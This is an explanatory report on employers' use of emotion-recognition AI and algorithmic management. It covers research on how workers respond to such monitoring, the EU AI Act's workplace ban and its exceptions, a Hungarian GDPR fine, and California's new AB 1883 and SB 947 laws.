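The fourth experiment is the most useful for employers. When the purpose was evaluation, people's intention to quit was 0.28 points higher under an algorithm than under a person, though that difference could be due to chance. When the purpose was development, the difference disappeared. Changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to development lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points. The employer's use of the recording therefore seems to matter more than whether an algorithm or a person listens to it.

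That gives employers a reason to say "coaching", however they later use the scores. Participants in the experiment had no reason to doubt what they read, but a worker who has seen a colleague disciplined over a coaching score would. The finding is also in tension with the meta-analysis, in which monitoring that included feedback was associated with more stress. Perhaps people expect feedback to be helpful but are worn down when it comes every few minutes. Siegel and colleagues wanted to test whether a developmental purpose reduces stress, but there were too few studies to do so.

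In five earlier experiments, reported in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found the opposite preference. People accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about being judged. Schlund and Zitek point out that the settings in that research were closer to development than evaluation, which would fit their own results.

If both are right, workers should mind emotion AI least when it gives them advice and nobody else sees the reading. A dashboard for managers has the drawbacks of both machine and human monitoring, since software rates the worker's tone and a manager then uses that rating to judge the worker.

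### A real bonus, decided by an algorithm

The experiments so far relied on memories, students or imagined jobs. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) ran an experiment closer to real work and compared it with a survey.

The survey covered 488 people in the UK, chosen to resemble the population. About 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, roughly twice as many as disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. When the AI manager's job was to understand personal feelings, 73% were averse, close to the 70% of Americans who told Pew they opposed employers analysing facial expressions. Acceptance was more closely linked to whether people expected to lose autonomy, have no way to appeal or be treated with disrespect than to whether they thought the AI would be competent.

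For the experiment, the researchers hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers took a 100-question personality test that lasted about 15 minutes. They knew they would get a $1.30 bonus only if their manager decided they had taken the test seriously. The manager was a researcher for some workers and an algorithm for others. Both applied the same rules, such as checking whether the answers varied a plausible amount.

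The next day, workers heard the verdict. The researchers deliberately gave half of those who came back the wrong one, so some careful workers learned that they had lost their bonus and some careless ones learned that they had won it. (The researchers later explained this and paid everyone who had earned the bonus or been told they would get it.)

Workers responded in almost the same way to an algorithm as to a human manager. About 64% in both groups took the test seriously, and 74% of those with an algorithm came back the next day, compared with 70% of those with a human. Motivation, sense of autonomy and willingness to do a similar task again were also much the same. Careful workers who lost the bonus felt unfairly treated, but no more so by an algorithm than by a person.

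The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect on effort but not a modest one. I estimate that a gap of 8 percentage points in either direction would still fit the data.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose 2025 review summarises the experiment, describe the contrast with the survey as a gap between attitudes and behaviour. But the two parts involved different people in different countries, and they answered different questions. Someone can oppose replacing managers with AI and still fill in a questionnaire carefully for $1.30. These workers were also used to software assigning and checking their work, had no career at stake and could leave at any time. An office worker who gets a low score from emotion AI has to see the same manager again on Monday.

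Timing may be one reason the students under "AI" monitoring did worse when these workers didn't. The students got a message in the middle of a creative task saying they weren't doing enough, while the online workers heard nothing until the next day. If timing did matter, software that interrupts a phone call with advice may do more harm than software that scores the call afterwards.

People who put in equal effort may not feel equally good about it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite five studies in which people felt they had lower status under an algorithm than under a human manager, including some who took instructions from a live AI manager. In other research, people found the same supportive message less empathetic when they thought AI had written it. That could be a problem for wellbeing tools that detect stress and then send a supportive message.

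### Why people object and then comply

Fear of losing the job is the simplest explanation. Cheon and Erickson cite research suggesting that algorithmic monitoring in warehouses works especially well on people with few other job options. Dong and colleagues warn that workers who feel insecure may exaggerate their satisfaction to researchers because they suspect their employer will see the answers. This could partly explain why case studies of workers who already have AI managers tend to be more positive than surveys of people who imagine having one.

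Other workers comply because they don't know the software is there, and from the outside they look exactly like workers who don't mind it.

Selection can make a workforce look as if it has changed its mind. Suppose 60 out of 100 employees dislike a new system. Over the next year, 20 of them leave, and the company replaces them with people who don't mind it. A second survey would find that only 40 dislike it, although nobody's opinion has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

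Some people probably do get used to it. Dong and colleagues point out that people are poor at predicting their own feelings and tend to underestimate how well they will adapt. They also mention that people in one study expected job interviews with AI to be less fair than interviews with humans, while people in another study, who had tried simulated interviews, rated the two about equally fair. Survey respondents with no experience of AI managers may also be thinking of alarming news stories, or answering an easier question, such as whether they like things as they are.

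Workers can get used to the software without approving of it. A worker may stop noticing the camera and still vote to remove it. Others may accept the software for good reasons, such as because it advises them fairly or protects them from a biased manager. All of these workers could give the same answer in a satisfaction survey.

A field trial of emotion AI could separate these explanations, but none of the experiments above was a field trial. An employer would introduce the software in randomly chosen teams and tell everyone what it does. In some of those teams the readings would go only to the worker, and in others they would go to a manager. Workers could switch the software off without their manager finding out, which would show how much of their cooperation depends on fear. Outside researchers would collect anonymous answers and track who complained, took sick leave or left, since a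 later staff survey would miss those who had left. The trial would be difficult to run ethically, because the workers who most need protection are the least free to refuse.

### What resistance looks like

Open refusal is only one kind of resistance, and probably not the most common. Warehouses are a good place to look for other kinds, because they have monitored workers in detail for years and researchers have spent time with those workers. However, warehouse scanners measure speed, so this is evidence about algorithmic management rather than emotion-reading AI.

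Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers, following their online communities and interviewing 16 people. Amazon tracks work through handheld devices and barcodes on products and workers' badges, and uses the results to calculate productivity rates. The recorded work didn't always match the work people had done, and someone had to correct the mismatch. Workers felt the company treated them as numbers, and they responded with what they called "tricks" for dealing with the tracking system.

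The researchers compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a factory, where workers made a contest out of beating their quotas. Winning made a dull job more bearable and gave them a feeling of control, but it also meant they produced more for the company. Workers who use a trick can likewise be resisting the system and going along with it at the same time. Cheon and Erickson therefore distinguish resistance that involves some consent, whether active or passive, from resistance that involves none.

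This makes compliance hard to measure from the outside. A manager can see from the numbers that a worker meets the target, but not whether they are content, frightened or gaming the system.

Some forms of emotion AI would be easy to game. A Burger King employee can raise their friendliness score by saying "thank you" twice to every customer, without being any friendlier. Tone and facial expression take more effort to fake, and people game those measures by masking what they feel. The teacher who kept her face still during remote lessons did this, as do some students whose exams are monitored by software that looks for suspicious movements. Schlund and Zitek quote one such student: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now."

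Students' resistance to exam monitoring also became public, growing from complaints into organised protests and lawsuits. Students may have found protesting easier than employees would, since a university is less likely to expel a student for complaining than a company is to fire a worker for it.

*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 European online workers three times. It argues that decontextualisation, where the system judges behaviour without the circumstances that explain it, is an important factor in pushing people from complying to resisting. Emotion AI is especially open to this objection because a score doesn't show what caused the feeling.

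Quitting is the clearest form of resistance, but it is hard to count. In Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment, people who imagined working in sales leaned towards quitting when an algorithm evaluated their calls, but they had no income to lose by leaving. In real workplaces, people leave for many reasons at once.

Objecting through a union spreads the risk among workers, because an employer can't easily dismiss everyone who objects. But union action depends on workers being able to talk to each other without the employer listening. Collins (2026), in *Amazon accused of using 'Orwellian' AI-powered union surveillance system*, reports an accusation that Amazon used AI to monitor union activity at sites in Canada, the UK and elsewhere. Workers who only suspect such monitoring could still keep quiet, and an employer might then mistake their silence for acceptance.

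## What does European Union law forbid?

European Union law bans employers from using AI to infer the emotions of workers or job applicants from their faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It probably doesn't cover software that reads the wording of staff messages, and it leaves most algorithmic management legal.

### What counts as inferring an emotion?

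Article 5(1)(f) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The article doesn't define these terms, so the main guide to their meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

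Article 3 of the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as AI for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Commission interprets biometric data broadly, to include gait, heartbeat, brain activity and typing rhythm as well as faces and voices. It also interprets "emotions" broadly, so a vendor can't escape the ban by claiming that its software detects an angry attitude rather than anger.

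Under Recital 18, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a raised voice, doesn't count as emotion recognition either, unless the software uses it to infer what the person feels.

This second limit means that the ban depends on whether the system labels what it measures as an emotion. Call-centre software may show an agent the message "you are speaking loudly" but not "you sound angry", even if it measured only loudness in both cases. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile, which is legal. Counting how often restaurant staff say "thank you", as Burger King does in the United States, would presumably be outside the ban too, but scoring their tone for friendliness might not be.

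The ban only covers using software to infer workers' emotions, so a manager who receives a count of smiles can still decide that the worker with the fewest is unhappy.

Stress is harder to classify, because it is partly physical and the Act lists it as neither an emotion nor a physical state. The Commission treats it as covered by the ban, and gives the example of an employer measuring workers' anxiety from their stress levels. A wristband that reports only heart rate would be easier to defend than one that turns heart rate into a stress score.

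### Who can break the law, and whom does it protect?

The ban applies to sellers and employers. A vendor breaks it by placing a banned system "on the market", which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A company that builds a system for its own staff breaks the ban by putting that system "into service", and an employer that buys one breaks the ban by using it. The ban also covers vendors outside the EU. If an American company analyses calls on American servers and sends the scores to a manager in Germany, the Act applies because the output is meant for use in the EU.

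The Commission reads "workplace" as any physical or virtual place where people work, including cars, shops and video calls. Its reading covers contractors, trainees, volunteers and the self-employed. It also covers job applicants, although the article doesn't mention them. The Commission argues that applicants already have less power than the employer, and that other parts of the Act treat recruitment as part of employment.

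The EU rule makes no exception for consent. This matters because workers who agree to emotion AI may have little choice. The American call-centre worker, for example, had to sign a form to keep his job, and his signature wouldn't have made the software legal under the EU rule.

### Why did legislators choose a ban?

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a labour law commentary that welcomes the addition. Legislators justified the ban in *Recital 44* by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, and named limited reliability, specificity and generalisability as the main shortcomings. These are three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions in their 2019 review.

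Legislators also thought that the systems could discriminate and intrude on people's rights, and that the imbalance of power in the workplace made both problems worse.

Better software would weaken the scientific objection and might reduce discrimination. But it wouldn't make the systems less intrusive or change the balance of power between employers and workers, so part of the case for the ban would remain.

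### How wide are the medical and safety exceptions?

The Act doesn't explain what "medical or safety reasons" means, and many employers could claim to have one. The Commission therefore interprets the exception narrowly:

- Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.
- "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify.
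- The employer must show that the system is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work.
- The employer can't use the data for anything else, such as judging performance.

Monitoring general wellbeing doesn't qualify, and neither does looking for burnout or depression. This rules out several of the purposes that respondents in the American vignette experiment disliked least, such as identifying who needs support. The purpose they objected to least, detecting a risk of harm to others, might qualify in some cases because it concerns life and health. An employer would still have to show that reading everyone's emotions was necessary, which would be difficult because many of the alarms would be false.

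An employer could measure stress or boredom where a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, such as in work with hazardous chemicals. The Commission also accepts tools that help autistic employees, including by interpreting colleagues' emotions for them. In that case, the software helps one person by reading the emotions of others, and the guidelines don't explain what protection those colleagues would have.

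### Five cases

| Use | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring call-centre agents' emotions from their voices | Banned |
| Scoring only the customers' emotions on the same calls | Allowed |
| Scoring emotions in a video job interview | Banned |
| Detecting drowsiness in a lorry driver | Allowed |
| Analysing sentiment in the text of staff messages | Disputed, but allowed on the Commission's reading |

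**Call-centre agents.** The Commission uses almost exactly this case as an example of the ban. But it would allow emotion AI for an agent's personal training if the results don't go to human resources and can't affect the agent's assessment, promotion or working relationship. Those conditions would hold employers to the promise that a tool is only for coaching, a promise that mattered a great deal to participants in Schlund and Zitek's experiment. However, Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training, so a court might reject the Commission's.

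The ban protects people at work, not customers, so a call centre can use software to warn agents that a caller is getting angry. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* adds the condition that the software mustn't track the agents' emotions at the same time. Since both voices are on the call, the employer needs software that reliably separates them.

An employer could still rank agents by how angry their customers become. This affects the agents without inferring their emotions, so the ban doesn't clearly apply. The ranking would probably fall under the Act's rules for high-risk employment systems, which don't apply yet.

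Software that rates a job applicant as nervous or enthusiastic from their face or voice in an interview is illegal if the Commission is right that applicants are covered. The law is less clear about software that claims to detect a lasting trait, such as conscientiousness. Recital 16 mentions personality traits under biometric categorisation, a separate practice that is banned only for certain sensitive traits, such as race and religion. A vendor might therefore describe a smile as evidence of personality instead of emotion.

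Using a camera to detect drowsiness in lorry drivers is legal because fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion, so the employer doesn't need the safety exception. The Commission's limits on reusing data come with that exception, so they don't apply to fatigue data, though data protection law still does. If the employer used the same camera to detect boredom or anger, it would need the exception and would have to follow those limits.

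**Staff messages.** The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which includes how someone types but not what they write. Its example of a legal use is software that judges the tone of an article, which is very different from a manager scanning employees' chats for discontent.

The Act's wording gives some support to a wider ban. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, and it refers to AI systems that infer emotions, not to the "emotion recognition systems" that Article 3 limits to biometric data. Lawyers often assume that legislators who use different words mean different things. But recital 44 mentions biometric data when it explains the ban, and the Commission argues that the Act's rules on emotion recognition should all have the same scope. The Commission's reading seems more likely to win, though the question remains open until the Court of Justice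 decides it.

A vendor could similarly argue that measurements of a voice's pitch and loudness aren't biometric data because they can't identify anyone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is biometric only if it can be used to identify someone. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition, but under recital 14, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition. The Commission rejects the vendor's reading, which would exempt much of the software that the ban is meant to stop.

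### What about readings for a whole team?

The group-level meeting tool that Behn and colleagues described to German employees is probably illegal now. The Commission's examples of banned uses include software that monitors the emotional tone of hybrid teams from voices and images in video calls, even when the aim is to prevent conflict.

But it also says that crowd-control systems are outside the ban if they measure only the general noise and mood of a place, because they don't infer any particular person's emotions. A vendor could make the same argument about a meeting tool that never produces a reading for an individual. The argument would be weaker for a very small team, and for software that calculates individual scores before averaging them.

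### When did the rules take effect?

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the ban did not apply until six months later. Some accounts mix up the two dates. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), for example, gives the right date for the ban, but first describes the Act as imposing requirements on emotion AI "since coming into force on 1 August 2024".

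| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on emotion AI at work began to apply |
| 4 February 2025 | The Commission published its guidelines |
| 2 August 2025 | Authorities could start enforcing the ban |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk employment systems are due to apply |

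The European Commission (2025) confirms in its answers to common questions that the ban applies regardless of when a system went on sale, so an employer that installed emotion AI in 2020 had to stop using it.

The ban on emotion AI at work stayed in force after the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which caused further confusion because many people heard that it had delayed the AI Act. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, by 16 months from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review explains. The ban was already in force, and the law rolled back nothing already in force, according to an independent online guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

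The Omnibus also added two prohibitions, neither of which concerns emotion AI. They cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

The delay matters most for uses just outside the ban. Emotion recognition used on customers counts as high-risk, as does much of the software that screens applicants or evaluates workers. Until December 2027, companies can use these systems without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, such as technical documentation and record-keeping.

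### Has anyone enforced the ban?

An employer or vendor that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. Authorities must take the interests of smaller companies into account when setting fines.

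About a year after the ban began, no authority had announced any enforcement of it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. National authorities share responsibility for enforcing the ban, and they had held the power to issue fines for only about half of that year.

The lack of recorded enforcement doesn't show that employers are complying. Workers can't report software they don't know about, and an inspector who examines a call-centre system may find it hard to tell whether a feature labelled "engagement" infers an emotion or measures talking speed. Some employers and vendors may also have switched off emotion-reading features without telling anyone, in which case the ban worked but enforcement records wouldn't show it.

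On 31 October 2024, three months before the workplace and education ban took effect, the Dutch data protection authority asked for views on it. EPIC was among those who replied. Respondents had to work from the Act's text because the Commission hadn't yet published its guidelines.

### The Hungarian bank that analysed its calls

Like the AI Act, the GDPR limits emotion AI. It has applied since 2018 to nearly any use of personal data, including data about emotions, but it doesn't list emotions among the special categories of data that get extra protection, such as health or union membership.

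The best-known case is Hungarian. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and each night its software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. It then listed customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff chose which ones to call back. The bank kept the results for 45 days, according to the Hungarian data protection authority's summary, which appears in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's data protection authorities.)

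The bank didn't tell customers about the analysis or give them a way to object to it. It argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data, but each call had a unique number that could be linked to the customer, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The bank had recognised a high risk to people's rights in its impact assessment, but had not put the safeguards it listed there into practice.

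In February 2022, the authority found that the bank had broken several GDPR rules, including those on lawfulness, transparency and the right to object. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and fined it 250 million forints (about €650,000). The fine was still Hungary's largest under the GDPR when the law firm CMS reviewed the country's enforcement in 2025.

Most accounts of the case focus on customers, but CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* reports that the bank also used the results to rate the quality of work and make its call-handling staff more efficient. A company can easily end up managing its workers with a tool it introduced to understand its customers.

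If the bank did the same today, the AI Act's ban wouldn't cover its analysis of customers. The GDPR would still apply, because Article 5 of the AI Act leaves other EU prohibitions in place. "Allowed" in the table of cases above therefore means only that the AI Act's ban doesn't apply.

The same reasoning could protect workers whose employer analyses their messages. Even if the Court of Justice agrees with the Commission that the ban doesn't cover text, the employer still needs a legal basis for the analysis and has to tell staff about it. The Hungarian decision suggests that an assessment nobody acts on won't be enough.

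### What does EU law do about algorithmic management?

The AI Act doesn't ban algorithmic management in general. Software can assign shifts, track speed or recommend whom to dismiss without inferring anyone's emotions. From December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will set conditions on many of these uses without forbidding them.

These rules don't closely match public opinion. Most people in the Eurobarometer survey opposed automatic dismissal, but the AI Act doesn't specifically ban it. The GDPR offers some protection by giving people rights against important decisions made solely by software.

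People who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, have stronger legal protection. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put a 2024 directive on platform work into national law. Its Article 7 forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". Because the ban is not limited to biometric data, it should cover a rider's messages as well as their voice. Office workers have no equally clear protection for their messages.

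Article 2(11) of the AI Act also lets EU countries keep or pass laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. The Commission notes that a country could forbid emotion AI at work even when it is used for medical purposes. Unions can negotiate stricter limits in collective agreements, which may be the quickest way to cover staff messages at a particular company.

### Is the ban too weak or too strict?

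The law's biggest weakness is that it probably doesn't cover text. An employer that can't score an agent's tone of voice could transcribe the call and score the words instead. This might not lose much accuracy, because transcripts worked about as well as voices for judging positive and negative feelings in tests by El-Tawil and colleagues. Workers who think their feelings are none of the employer's business would object to both methods for the same reason.

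Closing the gap would be difficult, though, because any modern chatbot can detect that an employee sounds frustrated and adjust its reply. A ban on inferring emotions from text could make ordinary AI office assistants illegal unless it covered only inferences that reach the employer or affect decisions about the worker. That narrower rule seems workable, and it would address most of the fears workers described to researchers.

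The safety exception is another possible weakness. Most factories have dangerous machines, so a factory could call its stress monitoring a safety measure. The Commission's conditions would stop much of this if authorities applied them, but the conditions are in non-binding guidelines, and the employer is the first to decide whether the exception applies. Requiring employers to register each use of the exception would make abuse easier to find.

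The ban may also block tools that some workers want, such as the burnout alert that one man hoped for in the survey by Corvite and colleagues. The best reply is that such a tool would have to read his colleagues' emotions too, including those of people who would be harmed if their employer knew how they felt.

A stress reading that only the worker sees avoids most of the objections about employers' power. But the Commission says that employers can't provide devices that measure anxiety from stress levels, and it makes no general exception for private readings, though the training exception might cover some of them. Workers can buy a wristband themselves, because the Act doesn't count people as users of a system, or "deployers", when they use it for personal, non-professional purposes. That leaves out workers who can't afford one, but it removes the risk that the employer will later ask for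 the data.

The ban also makes it harder to find out whether emotion AI could help. Most field trials that randomly assigned it to some teams would now be illegal in the EU. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but a commercial product that an employer tries out on its staff would be unlikely to qualify. Researchers would probably need to build their own system and keep its readings away from managers. They could then study whether the readings help the workers who receive them, but not what happens when a manager sees them.

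## What do other jurisdictions allow?

From 1 January 2027, employers in California may not use AI surveillance tools to infer their employees' emotions. This ban probably covers emotions inferred from the wording of staff messages, which the EU's ban probably doesn't. But it leaves out job applicants, and its penalties are much smaller than the EU's. In the UK, Japan, South Korea, China and Australia, the main limits on emotion AI at work come from broader laws on privacy, AI or discrimination.

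### What California has banned

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 1883, on 30 September 2026. Some later articles missed this, including Santiago's (2026) *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, which reported two days afterwards that the bill was still awaiting the governor's decision. AB 1883 doesn't set its own start date, so it follows the state's usual timetable. Bills signed in 2026 become law on 1 January 2027, according to CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce.

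The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Neural data means measurements of activity in the brain or nerves, such as brain waves recorded by a headband. A watch that estimates stress from heart rate probably doesn't collect neural data, but its stress score could still count as an inference about an emotional state. The law doesn't define "emotional state", so it's unclear whether stress and tiredness are included.

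The ban applies to private companies and public bodies, including cities, school districts and the University of California. It also applies to labour contractors and the companies that hire through them. Like the EU ban, it makes no exception for workers who consent. Unlike the EU's, it puts no duties on the companies that sell the software.

The ban doesn't appear to cover job applicants, because it prohibits using these tools on "employees", and the law defines an employee as a person employed by an employer. A company could therefore still score an applicant's emotions in a video interview, unless the applicant already works there and is applying for a promotion.

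The ban doesn't cover independent contractors either. An April draft did, but business groups objected. The ban therefore leaves out the many app-based drivers whom California law treats as contractors. In the EU, platform workers like these have some of the strongest protection against emotion AI.

### Does the ban cover messages and customers?

The law defines a surveillance tool as anything that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour "by means other than direct observation by a person". Software that scans chat messages for signs of discontent seems to fit this definition, since it collects communications.

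The bill's history supports this reading. The March draft, as described in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883* (2026), tied emotion recognition to biometric data, but the final text doesn't. An Associated Press story, published as ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), describes a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data, which is narrower than the one the legislature passed.

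A vendor probably couldn't avoid the law by arguing that its product only analyses messages the email system has already collected, because the law also covers systems that "facilitate" collection, and an employer would be using the two products together. An employer has a better defence if it uses an ordinary AI assistant that detects a worker's frustration and softens its reply. The law bans using a tool *for* recognising emotions, and the employer could say that it bought the assistant for something else.

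The law on customers is less clear than in Europe. The ban covers only tools that employers use on employees, but the emotional state can be that of any "individual". If call-centre software records both sides of a call and scores only the customer's anger, a court could decide that it breaks the ban, or that "individual" means only the employee, since the rest of the law is about employees.

### How wide is the safety exception?

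Under one clause, employers can still use surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The clause could mean either that safety tools may infer emotions or that they are allowed only if they don't.

The drafts give conflicting evidence about how wide the bill's exception for safety tools is. In April, the bill allowed these tools only if they made no inferences about emotions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). The final text dropped that explicit condition, which suggests a wide exception. But the official summary of a later draft described safety uses as exempt, and legislators then removed those words, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). Their removal suggests a narrow exception.

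The answer affects products such as SmartCap, a headband that mining companies can use to detect fatigue from brain waves. On the narrow reading, California employers couldn't use it because it collects neural data. On the wide reading, they could use it, and might also try to justify emotion AI as a safety measure without having to show that no less intrusive method would work.

A clearer exemption covers federal work on aircraft development, national security, defence and space. It applies only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract, so an aerospace company would probably find it hard to justify using the tool on its canteen staff.

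| | EU ban | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of staff messages | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Job applicants | Covered, on the Commission's reading | Apparently not covered |
| Independent contractors | Covered, on the Commission's reading | Not covered |
| Companies that sell the software | Covered | Not covered |
| Customers' emotions | Not covered | Unclear |
| Medical exception | Yes | No |
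| Safety exception | Yes, with strict conditions on the Commission's reading | Yes, but its scope is unclear |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

### What would a violation cost?

The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose, as an invented example, that a call centre uses emotion AI on 200 agents who each take 30 calls a day. If each agent counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $100,000. If each call counts, it is $3 million a day. *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*, a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, also notes that the penalties could add up.

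The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and ask a court to order the employer to stop and to award punitive damages. Earlier drafts also let workers sue, but according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the bill's author removed that right in the Senate Appropriations Committee. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, so lawyers will probably argue about what employees can do on their own.

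Leaving enforcement to officials is a weakness because workers often don't know about the technology, and officials with many other labour laws to enforce are unlikely to look for it.

### What unions and businesses argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored AB 1883, told legislators about software used in call centres at the insurers MetLife and Humana. The software, from Verint (formerly Cogito), monitored whether agents sounded happy and receptive, and showed supervisors which agents had needed the most prompts. The unions argued that such tools may miss cultural differences and label some people's speech as aggressive. They also worried about software that predicts which groups of workers are likely to unionise.

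California already gives people rights to see their data and to opt out of some uses. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that workers need more than this because they have less power over an employer than a customer has over a shop. That argument doesn't depend on how accurate the technology is.

The business coalition, which included the technology lobby group TechNet, feared the bill would block uses such as detecting shouts for help, spotting unsafe driving, and flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The first two don't require inferring emotions. The third might, if the software decides that an employee sounded hostile, so that objection applies to the law as passed.

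Most of the coalition's other objections were to parts of the bill that legislators later dropped. For instance, the April draft banned tools that inferred information about protected activity such as strikes, and security cameras would have filmed workers on strike. The draft also restricted face recognition and the analysis of how people walk.

### Can software fire someone in California?

Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on the same day. It covers algorithmic management and applies from 1 July 2027. It forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

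An employer that relies primarily on the system must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the software's output or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of the data.

Domino's drivers who have to use the Drivosity app would be an interesting test of California's bill. If locking a driver out of the app counts as discipline, an employer couldn't base that decision on the driver's score alone. But the person reviewing the decision could check the score against the same trip data that produced it, and might miss whatever the app missed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* explains that an earlier version of the bill required reviewers to carry out their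 own investigation.

Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the law puts the burden of proof on the employer, which must show that it either followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. The penalty is $500 per violation.

SB 947 doesn't mention emotions, but it forbids using automated systems to infer an employee's protected status. In California, protected status includes mental disability, so an employer that used software to identify workers with depression could break this law as well as AB 1883.

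Supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-help website, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. Of those, 20% (12% of all the managers) let it make final decisions without human input. A website's survey is weak evidence for the exact figure, but it suggests that some employers already do what the law forbids.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that the bill would raise costs, expose small firms to lawsuits over minor mistakes and discourage tools that could reduce bias. They also objected that it wasn't limited to decisions made by software alone. Some of these objections still apply, because employers must now work out when they are relying "primarily" on software, a term the law doesn't define.

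Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, partly because it required employers to send notices even about harmless tools. SB 947 dropped the duty to tell job applicants about automated systems, so neither of the new laws does much for people looking for work.

### What protects workers in the rest of the United States?

In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said there are "literally no rules of the road" for how employers use electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. This is a slight exaggeration for emotion AI, since several older laws restrict parts of it.

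The 1988 federal law on lie detectors covers devices that analyse stress in the voice, but only when employers use them to judge honesty. A vendor could avoid the law by selling a score for nervousness, even if the recruiter treats nervous applicants as liars. Massachusetts has its own lie-detector law, and a man who applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS sued under it over a video interview that allegedly analysed his face. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2024.

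Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, employers can't require a medical examination before making a job offer, and can require one of existing staff only for job-related reasons. Software that claims to detect depression might count as a medical examination, but software that scores "engagement" probably wouldn't, even if depressed people score badly on it. Applicants with facial paralysis can ask for a different kind of interview, but they first need to know that software will analyze their faces.

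Discrimination law covers emotion AI that puts people of one race or sex at a disadvantage. This disadvantage is hard to prove, because a rejected applicant can't see how the software scored everyone else. California's civil rights rules on automated systems, in force since October 2025, expressly cover the analysis of facial expressions, word choice and voice in online interviews, according to K&L Gates' *California Employment Law Update for 2026* (2025). Employers can still use the software, but they are liable for discriminatory results.

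Other state laws rely on consent. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written consent before a company collects voiceprints or scans of face geometry. It also lets people sue for $1,000 or more, which gives companies a much stronger incentive to comply than most privacy laws do. But employers can make consent a condition of employment, so the act wouldn't help a worker who has to sign to keep the job. It also may not cover software that reads a person's expression but can't identify them.

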